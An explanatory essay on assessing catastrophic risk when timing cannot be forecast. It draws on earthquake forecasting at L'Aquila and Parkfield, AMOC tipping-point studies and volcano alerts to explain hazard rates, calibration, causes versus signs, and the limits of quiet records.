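# Monitoring the causes of catastrophic risks when their timing cannot be forecast

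## What is the difference between predicting a catastrophe and assessing its risk?

Nobody can name the year of the next great earthquake in California, the next influenza pandemic or the next banking collapse. But people can observe many of the conditions that make these events more likely or more deadly, such as strain on a fault, brittle houses, banks with little capital, and viruses that spread from birds to farm workers. Some fields have monitored conditions like these for decades, while others, including the study of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, began recently. This monitoring depends on a distinction between predicting an event and assessing its risk. Seismologists have drawn that distinction with particular care because the public keeps asking them for dates and they can supply only probabilities.

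On 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. The Italian authorities then appointed an international commission to report on what people can know about earthquakes in advance. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), defines a prediction as a deterministic statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a particular region, time window and magnitude range. A forecast gives a probability, greater than zero and less than one, that such an earthquake will occur.

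Scientists had forecast a high earthquake hazard at L'Aquila but had no valid prediction of when an earthquake would strike. A hazard model published in 2004 had placed the city in one of the most dangerous zones in Italy, a belt about 30 km wide along the central Apennines. The fault that broke was known to be active, but geologists had mapped it only roughly. Small earthquakes had shaken the area since January, and a local technician who measured radon gas issued several predictions, at least two of which were false alarms. Officials replied that no validated method of prediction existed and that a substantially larger earthquake remained improbable. A larger earthquake then struck, in a zone where seismologists had long expected one eventually.

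In *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) uses "early warning" only for an alert sent after the rupture has begun, seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking arrives. The agency mostly applies "forecast" to aftershocks over short windows, and "probability" to the chance of an earthquake over many years. A prediction must name the date and time, the location and the magnitude.

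A prediction states that a specific event will occur within a stated, narrow range of time, place and size. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that an event of a given kind will occur within a stated period, which may be a week or thirty years. Nobody has found a reliable way to predict large earthquakes, but USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region during that period.

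### Three questions about a badly built town

A town council that knows the probability of shaking still needs a risk assessment to judge how worried to be. The assessment can be made with or without a date for the event. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard formulation, which reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x): the scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets.

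Take an imaginary town of brick houses above an active fault, with invented numbers:

| What can happen | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate earthquake | 2% | 5 | 3% |
| Strong earthquake by day, many people outdoors | 0.7% | 400 | 1% |
| Strong earthquake at night, nearly everyone indoors | 0.3% | 2,000 | 0.3% |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting it against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Engineers often reduce such a table to a single number. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the common formula for risk, probability multiplied by consequences, which for this town comes to 8.9 deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick find that formula misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident whenever the products match.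 A town that loses nine people every year has a different problem from one that loses nobody for generations and then loses 2,000 in a night. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence.

A sceptic can object that the table is incomplete, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Critics made this objection to a large American study of nuclear reactor accidents in the 1970s. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point but deny that it counts against reactors in particular, because the list for any alternative is incomplete too. They then add a row for "other" scenarios and ask what probability it deserves, given that none has happened so far. This row helps more with their second question, how likely a scenario is, than with their third, what its consequences would be, because a long record without an unlisted event limits how often such events can occur but is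 much weaker evidence of how many people one would kill.

The earthquake is a hazard, meaning an event or process that can cause harm. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone but a great risk in a rowboat and a small one aboard a liner. Disaster researchers separate the factors that determine how much harm a hazard does. Nathaniel Cooke, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that introduces their models to forecasters, starts with exposure, meaning the people, buildings and other things present where the hazard can strike. Vulnerability is any feature of them that makes a given shock do more harm. In the imaginary town, everyone who lives above the fault is exposed, and the unreinforced brick makes them vulnerable. If the council strengthens the houses, their vulnerability falls but their exposure stays the same.

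Weak walls are also a driver, a condition that causes a catastrophe to be more likely or more severe. Reducing a driver lowers that probability or severity. Drivers have their own drivers. Cooke describes the Pressure and Release model, which runs from root causes (economic and political structures) through more immediate pressures to the unsafe conditions present when the hazard strikes. For example, the brick walls may be weak because the building inspectorate has no staff, which may in turn result from a housing shortage that rewards whoever builds fastest. The trigger is the immediate event that sets off the catastrophe once the drivers are in place, in this case the slip of the fault on a particular night. A risk model sets out the whole chain from hazard to harm, usually with a probability on each link.

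Cooke goes further, arguing that the outcome usually depends more on the vulnerabilities than on the hazard. He gives no figures for this rule of thumb, and he warns that the framework may not apply as neatly to global disasters as to local ones. The claim is plausible for the town. A strengthening programme that halved every number in the deaths column would cut the expected toll from 8.9 a year to about 4.5, and the council could carry it out without learning anything about when the fault will slip.

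### A rate without a date

The table lists chances per year. For an event that can come at any moment, the more exact quantity is the hazard rate, written λ: the probability per unit of time that the event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If λ stays constant, the probability of getting through T years without the event is exp(−λT), because the chance of surviving each short interval multiplies with the chance of surviving the next. The probability of at least one event in T years is therefore

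P = 1 − exp(−λT).

The two strong-earthquake rows in the table add up to 1% a year. With λ = 0.01 and T = 30, the formula gives P = 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. The mean wait is 1/λ, or 100 years, but the chance that a strong earthquake has struck passes one half around year 69, and 37% of such towns would still be waiting after a century. The mean therefore doesn't tell us when the earthquake is due. The most probable year for the first strong earthquake is always the coming one, at just under 1%, and the year after it is almost as likely.

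The formula can also convert a probability over many years into an annual one. The Italian map shows the ground acceleration that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. At a constant rate, this means about 0.2% a year, or once in 475 years on average. The 72% for the San Francisco Bay region corresponds to roughly 4.2% a year.

Most long-term earthquake probabilities assume a constant rate, which the USGS takes from the average frequency of past events. Under a constant rate, thirty quiet years do not change the chance of an earthquake in the next thirty. Seismologists do not always accept this assumption. In 2026 the USGS recalculated its Bay Area figure at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Quarnstrom (2026) reports in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* that the chance over three decades rose from 72% to 74.1%, and the figure for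 the San Andreas Fault alone from 21.9% to 25.5%. The figures rose because stress had built up on the faults during years without a major earthquake, ABC News reported in *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (2026). In a model of this kind, λ changes with time, so the formula uses the sum of the changing rates over the period instead of λT. The model still does not give a date for the next earthquake, and the seismologist Lucy Jones said of the San Andreas, "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow."

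Monitoring drivers means watching for changes in λ or in the damage an event would cause. A change can matter a great deal without making the event likely in any one year. If the town's rate tripled to 3% a year, the chance of a strong earthquake within thirty years would rise from 26% to 59%, but about 97 of every 100 years would still pass without one.

### How a risk assessment can be wrong

None of the figures in the last few paragraphs are predictions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attach much the same disclaimer to their tool for scoring influenza viruses. But an analyst who uses this disclaimer to avoid being tested is being evasive, because a risk assessment still makes a claim about the future. If the town's true rate is 5% a year, or 0.05%, then the analyst who estimated 1% was wrong, and the council has spent too little or too much.

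A risk assessment, like a prediction, can be too vague to check. Seismologists know this problem from amateur predictors. The USGS complains of statements so general that some earthquake will always fit them, such as one of magnitude 4 somewhere in the United States within 30 days. Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* adds the example of a large earthquake that will "eventually" strike a very active fault, which is true but nearly useless. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that qualitative risk assessments generally use adjectives, calling a risk "small" or bigger than some other risk. It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute a description of a risk as "elevated". An assessment that others can check has to state at least the kind of event, the period and a probability or range of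 probabilities.

Even then, one outcome is rarely enough to judge a risk assessment. USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999) put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the Bay region before 2030 at 70%. None has occurred so far, and about three years of the window remain. At the current estimated rate, the chance of one in that time is roughly one in eight. If none occurs, the 70% estimate could still have been sound, since it left a 30% chance of that outcome. But the absence of an earthquake would be some evidence for a lower estimate. An estimate of 10% in 1999 would have given the same outcome a 90% chance, so the evidence would favour it over the 70% estimate by three to one.

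USGS has revised its figure more than once. *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) gave 62% for the period before 2032, and the 72% figure came a decade later. The revisions reflect new data, new theories of how earthquakes recur, and different time windows. They are consistent with the view of Kaplan and Garrick, who treat a probability as a measure of what someone knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox would say that putting his hand in carries no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would disagree. This view explains why honest estimates change. It also gives a careless analyst another excuse, since she can always claim to have reported her state of knowledge correctly, so the estimates need to be tested against events.

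Risk estimates can be tested against many outcomes together. For example, an analyst might estimate that each of 200 towns has a 10% chance of a strong earthquake in the coming decade, with the towns far enough apart that one earthquake does not strike two of them. If her estimates are right, about 20 towns will be hit, though luck alone could easily make it 12 or 28. If 45 are hit, her estimates were wrong, even though she never predicted any particular earthquake. Forecasters use the term calibration, or reliability, for agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

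Reliability is not enough, because an analyst can achieve it by giving every town the average probability of 10%. Suppose a second analyst studies the faults and gives 20 of the towns 55% and the other 180 towns 5%. She also expects 20 earthquakes in all (11 in the first group and 9 in the second), but if she is right, her estimates are more useful to the councils because they show which towns are at higher risk. A common way to compare the two sets of estimates is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an earthquake and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. The uniform 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and the second analyst's estimates have one of about 0.07. Improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the uniform 10%, is called skill.

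Jordan and colleagues ask that forecasts show both reliability and skill. They want modellers to test forecasts against past records and then, continuously, against future earthquakes, because nobody can tune a model to results that are not yet known. Some forecasts have already passed such a test. From the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy's geophysical institute issued 24-hour forecasts of aftershocks, and later statistical tests showed that they tracked the sequence reliably and with significant skill. Aftershocks come in the thousands, so modellers have many events to test against. Large earthquakes are much harder to learn from, and the seismologist Leila Mizrahi says that current operational models fail to give future large earthquakes a high probability.

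When an event has never happened, the only evidence of its rate is the time that has passed without it. Kaplan and Garrick weigh this evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A century without the event would have a probability of 0.7% if the true rate were 5% a year, 37% if it were 1%, and 90% if it were 0.1%. A hundred years without the event therefore come close to ruling out the highest of these rates but do little to separate the other two. Analysts of very rare catastrophes often have records like this, which make high rates unlikely but are too short to distinguish a serious risk from a slight one.

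### Causes and signs

A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but forcing the needle up does not prevent the storm, because the needle responds to air pressure and does not affect it. Proposed earthquake precursors, such as radon in groundwater and odd animal behaviour, would likewise indicate an earthquake without causing it, if they worked. USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?* describes a Chinese forecast, made decades ago from small earthquakes and restless animals, that saved many lives by leading people to sleep outdoors. The next large earthquake in China had no precursors, and thousands died. Most supposed precursors also often occur without an earthquake following.

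The brick walls, by contrast, don't help anyone predict when the fault will slip, but they are a cause of the deaths, and stronger walls would mean fewer deaths. A good sign helps people who can act at the last moment, by leaving a building or closing a gas line, while knowing a cause helps people who can act years ahead. Nobody can do anything about some causes. Stress on the fault brings the earthquake nearer, for example, but no engineer knows how to relieve it safely. We can tell a cause from a sign by asking what would happen if somebody changed it and left the rest alone, which even a strong correlation in past records can't show.

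An indicator is a measurable quantity used to judge the state of a driver, and it need not be a cause itself. For example, the town might count the share of houses that hold a safety certificate. If the council then hands out certificates without inspecting anything, the indicator improves but the walls get no stronger. A threshold is a value of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated action is due. Jordan and colleagues recommend such thresholds for earthquake probabilities, and want governments to set them by comparing costs with benefits.

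Thresholds produce false alarms, but a false alarm means something different for a prediction than for a risk signal. The radon technician raised false alarms because the earthquakes he predicted did not happen. A signal of raised risk is a false alarm only if the risk has not risen. If the town's rate has gone from 1% to 3%, a warning is correct even though the year will most probably pass quietly. One quiet year therefore cannot show whether the warning was right. To judge the people who issue warnings, we have to compare what followed many of their warnings with what happened in years and places without one.

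The political scientists Ted Robert Gurr and Barbara Harff made a similar distinction in the study of genocide. They separated structural risk assessment, which identifies countries where standing conditions make mass killing more likely, from early warning, which follows events inside those countries for signs that killing may be close. Structural assessment can guide diplomacy and aid years ahead, but it doesn't predict when killing will start. Early warning covers the shorter period in which governments might evacuate people or send troops, and analysts need the structural list to choose which countries to watch. A country can stay on that list for decades without a massacre even if the analyst was right to include it. Testing the assessment requires comparing outcomes in all the listed countries with outcomes in the unlisted ones.

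## Why can some catastrophes not be dated, and what can still be known about them?

Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, and meteorologists can usually tell several days ahead where a hurricane will come ashore. Nobody can date a large earthquake or the collapse of an ocean current in advance, for four main reasons. The trigger may be unrelated to the slow build-up before it, as a dropped cigarette is unrelated to the months of drought that dried out a forest. Whether a small event grows into a large one may depend on details too fine to measure. There may be too few past events to show how often they happen. And people may react to a warning in ways that change what happens next. Even with all four obstacles, a forester can still measure how dry the forest is.

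### The earthquake that came eleven years late

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, a hamlet on the San Andreas Fault in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) argued that the same earthquake kept recurring. The main shocks of 1934 and 1966 had the same starting point and magnitude, and a foreshock of magnitude 5.1 preceded each by 17 minutes. Bakun and Lindh expected the next earthquake at the start of 1988, give or take 5.2 years at 95% confidence. The USGS still calls the prediction unusual for its precision and high degree of confidence. Scientists filled the valley with instruments, but the earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004, more than a decade after the predicted window ended.

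The window was narrow because Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake, which they supposed a strong foreshock had set off a decade early. The gaps between the earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Without 1934, the last two became a single gap of 44 years, or two gaps of 22. Bakun and Lindh fitted a straight line through the remaining five dates, using a model that allowed for early earthquakes but not late ones. If one keeps all five gaps and treats them as a sample from a bell curve, the 95% range for the next earthquake runs from 1966 to 2010, which contains the true date but would have been little use as a prediction.

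Other seismologists had noticed the problem before the earthquake came. Steven Ward of UC Santa Cruz warned in the Los Angeles Times (1993) that a series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more periodic than it is. He put the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield between 1985 and the end of 1992 at 32%. A constant rate of one every 22 years gives nearly the same figure, so by his estimate the apparent regularity added almost nothing to the forecast.

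The prediction was more accurate about place and size. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the earthquake had a magnitude of 6.0 and stayed within the expected stretch of fault. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 1985 statement was too vague in several respects to count as a prediction, and that such an earthquake was reasonably likely to happen by chance. Even so, the forecast of place was good enough to put instruments where the earthquake would strike, and the earthquake became the best recorded in the world up to that time.

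Those instruments, which included borehole strainmeters, water wells, and sensors for electric and magnetic fields, could have detected a short-term warning if there had been one. The Los Angeles Times' *Subtle Signs May Have Hinted at Earthquake* (2004) reported that early readings suggested slight movements in the 24 hours before the earthquake. But Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, found that the changes were not significant and did not have the form that theory predicts for a fault about to fail. They calculated that any slip just before the rupture took place in a patch less than 30 metres across and was no bigger than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake. The rupture then spread along about 20 km of fault. If a magnitude 6 earthquake starts this small, detecting the start is not enough to predict how large the earthquake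 will become.

### Would better instruments help?

*Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) argues that any small earthquake has some chance of cascading into a large one. Whether it does depends on countless details of the rock throughout a large volume, most of which cannot be measured. Physicists call a system in this condition self-organized critical. They usually illustrate it with a sandpile, on which one more grain may move nothing or bring down a whole slope. As evidence, the paper cites the sizes of earthquakes, which follow the same mathematical curve from the smallest to nearly the largest. If large earthquakes needed a special state of the fault, one might expect them to depart from that curve.

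Geller and colleagues also attacked the evidence for precursors. A group of prediction researchers had invited nominations of precursors that met stated standards, such as a precise definition of the anomaly and detection at more than one station. None of the 31 nominations fully met the standards. They even doubted the best-known success, the Chinese forecast before the Haicheng earthquake of 1975. Early accounts claimed very few deaths, but an official publication of 1988 gave 1,328. Small shocks felt for more than a day beforehand may also have driven residents out of their houses without any forecast.

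Other seismologists objected within months. Wyss (1997), in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, argued that foreshocks come days to months before 10% to 30% of large earthquakes, so some preparatory process must exist and someone might learn to measure it. He added that a fault has to accumulate strain, sometimes over centuries, before a great earthquake can release it. In the same exchange, Aceves and Park blamed impatience. They thought two monitoring experiments in California in the 1980s might have recorded the large earthquakes of 1989 and 1994 if researchers had kept them running.

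Geller and colleagues answered that seismologists can identify a foreshock only after the larger earthquake has happened, because no known feature distinguishes it from other small earthquakes. They compared the problem to car accidents. Speeding often precedes a crash, but few cases of speeding end in one, so the police can estimate the accident rate but cannot predict which driver will crash next.

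Evidence from Parkfield later gave both sides some support. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the strain released in 1966 had built up again long before 2004, yet the fault held for years. Wyss was right that a fault needs strain to rupture, but strain by itself does not determine when the rupture happens. Nearby earthquakes can also change the timing, and one in 1983 may have delayed the Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years. The lack of precursors in 2004 is strong evidence about that well-instrumented earthquake but weaker evidence about others.

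Geller and colleagues require warnings to be highly accurate because evacuations and states of emergency are expensive. *Rethinking earthquake prediction* disputes this standard because different users would take different measures, some of them less expensive. It also argues that the sandpile picture holds for whole continents but not for the area around a recent large rupture, where stress has dropped. If that is right, the time since the last great earthquake can help estimate the risk over the coming decades, as the recent recalculation for the Bay Area assumes, but it is not useful for predicting whether an earthquake will happen next week.

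### From hazard maps to daily probabilities

Geller and colleagues recommended basing building design on estimates of earthquake activity over 30 to 100 years and of the strength of shaking to expect. Seismologists map this hazard by combining the rates of earthquakes on all the known faults, and in the areas between them, with the way shaking weakens with distance. Italian engineers generally design ordinary buildings to protect life at the level of shaking that, according to the national map, has a 10% chance of being exceeded at the site in 50 years. They do not need to know the date of an earthquake, because the building has to stand whichever year the shaking comes.

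A map for a region is also less likely to fail than a prediction for one fault, because it does not depend on choosing the right fault. By 1997 the long-term predictions for Parkfield and for the Tokai region of Japan had both failed, while damaging earthquakes had struck at Northridge, Kobe and elsewhere on faults for which nobody had issued a prediction.

Because earthquakes cluster, seismologists can estimate how the chance of a large one changes over days and weeks. One earthquake raises the chance of others nearby, and a few of those are larger than the first. The probability of a large earthquake can therefore rise a hundredfold or more within days. But Jordan and colleagues note that it typically stays below 1% a day. This is because it starts so low. A town with a 1% chance of a strong earthquake each year has a chance of about 0.003% on an ordinary day. A hundredfold rise takes this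 to 0.3%, or nearly 2% over a week if the higher rate lasts.

It is hard to say how a town should respond to such a probability. Evacuating would prove unnecessary about 49 times in 50, but a family in an old brick house might reasonably sleep elsewhere for a week, and a hospital can check its generators. People can make these choices only if someone tells them both that the probability has risen and that it remains low.

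### No danger at L'Aquila

After months of small earthquakes around L'Aquila, Italy's Major Risks Commission met in the city on 31 March 2009. *Italian seismologists* (Mutter, 2012) reports the commission's view that "a major earthquake in the area is unlikely but can't be ruled out". That was scientifically defensible, but the public heard something different. The commission also saw no reason to suppose that a series of small earthquakes would lead to a strong one, which was easier to misunderstand. Most such series end without a large earthquake, but the chance of one is higher while a series is under way.

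A few hours before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said in a television interview that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the small shocks were discharging energy. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, viewers saw the interview after the meeting and could easily take it for the experts' conclusion. The claim about energy was wrong. Each step in magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so it would take some 30,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3.3 to release as much as one of 6.3. The prosecution later named 29 people who, it said, would otherwise have gone outside on the night of 6 April but stayed at home and died.

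In October 2012, a court convicted all seven defendants of manslaughter. Prosecutors objected to a flawed assessment of risk and the reassurance that followed from it, although many headlines said the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). Rosen wrote in the geophysics magazine *Eos* that a wiretap had suggested De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, called the meeting as a media move to calm the public. Judges acquitted Bertolaso in 2016 (ANSA, *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial*, 2016).

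The seismologist Thomas Jordan told Live Science that the commission "got snookered into answering a simple yes or no question" about whether a large earthquake would strike. The local technician's predictions had created pressure for a denial, and denying that anyone could predict an earthquake became denying that one might come. The second denial was itself a prediction, and it had no more support than the technician's. Italy has since set up a system for short-term forecasting, following the report by Jordan and colleagues. KQED describes the open sharing of forecasts as one of the system's two principles.

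### An ocean current that may be losing its grip

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Models and evidence from ancient climates suggest that it can switch abruptly from a strong state to a weak one. This has not happened since people began measuring the ocean, so climate scientists have no modern collapses to count and look for signs that the current has become less stable.

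A marble in a steep bowl quickly rolls back to the bottom after each small, random push. If the bowl slowly flattens, the marble takes longer to return, which scientists call critical slowing down. Its position at one moment then more closely resembles its position a moment earlier, so the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements) rises. New pushes also arrive before the marble has recovered from earlier ones, so it strays further and the variance of its position rises.

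The standard equation for small disturbances makes both effects exact. Let x be the distance from the bottom of the bowl, γ the restoring rate and σ the strength of the kicks dW:

dx = −γx dt + σ dW.

The pull that returns the marble weakens as γ falls and disappears when γ reaches zero. Measurements taken a time Δt apart have an autocorrelation of exp(−γΔt), and the variance settles at σ²/(2γ). If γ falls from 1 per year to 0.1, the correlation between one year and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold.

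*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes attempts to find this slowing in geological records. One record, from tropical Pacific sediment, gave an excellent "prediction" of the end of the ice-free greenhouse climate about 34 million years ago. But researchers choose such cases because the climate did tip, so they cannot show how often similar slowing occurs without tipping.

Estimating the date requires a further assumption about how the bowl flattens. The usual choice is the fold bifurcation, in which the stable state disappears when a control parameter α falls to zero. Near that point γ² is proportional to α, so if α shrinks steadily, γ² falls along a straight line that a researcher can extend to the year it reaches zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used a more refined version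 of this method, finding the values in the fold equation that made the observed record most probable. No direct record of the current is long enough, so they used sea surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic as a stand-in. They estimated that the current would collapse around the middle of this century.

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested that method and two simpler ones on 10,000 simulated records from a system with a single stable state, which therefore cannot tip. The simulation had a drifting average and random kicks that grew more alike over time, since the kicks from real weather are not independent either. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date every time. Extending the trend in autocorrelation gave one in about three quarters of the runs. A method that allows for changing kicks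 gave one in about half, as expected when chance alone tilts a flat trend up or down, and an ordinary significance test would have rejected those dates.

The Atlantic may still be able to tip despite this result, so Ben-Yami and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated systems that can. The Ditlevsens' method did best of the three when the system followed the fold equation exactly and received independent kicks. When the kicks grew more alike, it gave dates that were too early. It also did so on a slightly more realistic model of the circulation. That model has a fold too, but the fold equation describes it well only close to the tipping point, and nobody knows whether the Atlantic is close.

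Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the method to the real ocean, using several temperature datasets and several stand-ins for the current. The Ditlevsens' own stand-in gave dates from this century to the 3000s, depending on the dataset, and another gave a date after 4700. Part of the problem is that few ships took temperatures in the nineteenth century, and the technique that fills the gaps in the Ditlevsens' dataset smooths out variation where data are scarce. The variance therefore rose at least partly because measurements became denser. When Ben-Yami and colleagues included the uncertainty in the observations in their estimate of the tipping time, the range was 2050 to infinity.

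They do not conclude that the Atlantic circulation is safe. Their earlier analysis of several indirect measures of its strength allowed for the same uncertainties and still found a significant decline in how quickly it recovers from disturbances. Researchers can detect this loss of stability without assuming that the system will ever tip. They acknowledge that the signal may come from the subpolar waters, which may have a tipping point separate from that of the whole circulation.

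*New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2023) reports the first simulated collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) in a state-of-the-art climate model. Because the researchers knew when the simulated collapse occurred, they could check statistical warning signals against it, and they found that the signals depended on which years they analysed. They proposed using a physical indicator instead, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the collapse.

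*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and climate models. Because model data have no gaps, this makes it less likely that the signal comes from patchy old measurements. The models matched the observed signal only under warming beyond the goal of the Paris Agreement. The study infers that models overstate the stability of the current, which could therefore tip much earlier than they suggest. This raises the estimated risk but doesn't make the mid-century date reliable.

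*Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether there is a date to find, because random forcing can push a system out of its stable state while that state still exists. In the picture of the bowl, a run of kicks throws the marble over the rim before the bowl is flat. The slow build-up then affects only the hazard rate, the chance per year of going over. In the fold equation, the height of the rim is proportional to the cube of the restoring rate γ, so halving γ leaves an eighth of the height, and the hazard rate rises exponentially as the rim gets lower. A moderate loss of stability can therefore greatly increase the risk, while the year of the collapse still depends on chance. *Predicting tipping points* also questions whether the collapses seen in models are true switches between stable states, so even the basic picture remains uncertain.

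### Warnings that change the outcome

All the methods for dating the collapse assume that the pressure on the current will keep growing as it has so far. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that the warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly in a straight line since 1850. It would continue to do so only in an extreme scenario, with no climate policy and a rapidly growing fossil-fuel economy. A warning about the Atlantic is partly meant to make governments cut emissions, and if governments do so, the predicted date will be wrong.

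Unlike a geological fault, many hazards respond to forecasts because people change their behavior in response. A credible announcement that a bank will fail on Friday may lead depositors to empty it on Thursday, and a warning about an epidemic may keep enough people at home to shrink it. The forecaster would therefore have to predict how the public will react to the forecast, including the reactions of people who expect others to react. A risk assessment can partly avoid this problem by giving separate estimates for different choices, such as the chance of a collapse if emissions keep rising and the chance if they fall.

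Acting on warnings also makes it harder to learn from the past. If a government heeds a warning and no disaster follows, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

### How much a quiet record proves

A long quiet record makes high rates of catastrophe unlikely, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that it leaves plausible. Suppose an event has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that n quiet years leave reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5%:

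(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a century without the event, the upper limit is about 3% a year at 95% confidence. A rate of 3% a year would mean about a one-in-four chance of catastrophe every decade, so a century without the event does not rule out risks that no government should accept. Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without the event.

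Detecting a change in the risk by counting events is harder still. Suppose a town wants to know whether its yearly rate of strong earthquakes is 1% or has doubled to 2%. Over T years it should expect 0.01T events in the first case and 0.02T in the second, with standard deviations of about √(0.01T) and √(0.02T). The council picks a cut-off and concludes that the rate is 2% if the count exceeds it. It wants to raise the alarm wrongly only 5% of the time, so the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the lower average. It also wants to notice a true doubling 90% of the time, so the cut-off must lie 1.28 standard deviations below the higher average. Both conditions hold when

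0.01T + 1.645√(0.01T) = 0.02T − 1.28√(0.02T),

which gives T ≈ 1,200 years. The council would by then expect 12 earthquakes at the lower rate and 24 at the higher, with the cut-off just below 18. These figures use the bell curve as an approximation to the true distribution of counts, which is good enough here.

No town has such a record, and the rate would be unlikely to stay fixed for 1,200 years. Pooling the records of a hundred similar towns would cut the wait to twelve years. But there is only one Atlantic circulation, so pooling is impossible there, as it is for any catastrophe that would strike the whole world at once. Counts of past events therefore cannot show that some driver has doubled the yearly risk of such a catastrophe. The evidence has to come from an understanding of the mechanism, from smaller events of the same kind, or from similar systems that have failed, and each of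 these requires assumptions that may be wrong.

### Two volcanoes

Volcanoes often give more warning than faults because magma has to rise before it erupts. As it rises, it cracks rock, releases gas and makes the ground swell, and instruments can detect all three.

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam burst from its slopes in April 1991. Philippine and American volcanologists set up instruments and drew up a scale of five alert levels. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 meant one was possible within 24 hours. They declared level 3 on 5 June and level 4 on 7 June, after earthquakes and gas emissions had changed sharply. The main eruption, one of the largest of the twentieth century, came on 15 June. Several hundred people died, many of them under roofs that collapsed beneath wet ash, but tens of thousands had already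 left the area, and the evacuation probably saved thousands of lives. Nobody could have named the date in April, but the volcanologists narrowed the range of possible dates as evidence came in, and officials could act on the alert levels before the date was certain.

Mount Ontake in Japan erupted on 27 September 2014, shortly before noon on a clear Saturday, when many hikers were near the summit. More than 50 small earthquakes a day had shaken the volcano on 10 and 11 September. But the activity then declined and the ground showed no clear swelling, so the Japan Meteorological Agency left the alert at the lowest of its five levels. Continuous tremor began about 11 minutes before the eruption, and the slope began to tilt about 7 minutes before. The eruption left 63 people dead or missing. Hot water and steam near the surface had exploded without any large body of magma rising first, so the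 volcano showed little of the unrest that had helped forecasters at Pinatubo. Local authorities have since built shelters near the summit to protect hikers from falling rock if the next eruption also comes without warning.

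## When is it worth tracking causes if the date stays unknown?

The alert levels at Pinatubo saved lives because officials moved people out as the level rose. The new shelters at Ontake protect hikers at every alert level, including the lowest. For a government that cannot afford both kinds of protection, the value of monitoring depends mostly on what it would do with the results.

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better the expected outcome is when one can observe something before choosing. An observation that could not change anyone's choice has no such value. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental monitoring, notes that data may look "worthless" in retrospect if the manager would have acted the same way without them. But an observation can improve a choice without showing when a catastrophe will happen.

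### Paying for protection one year in five

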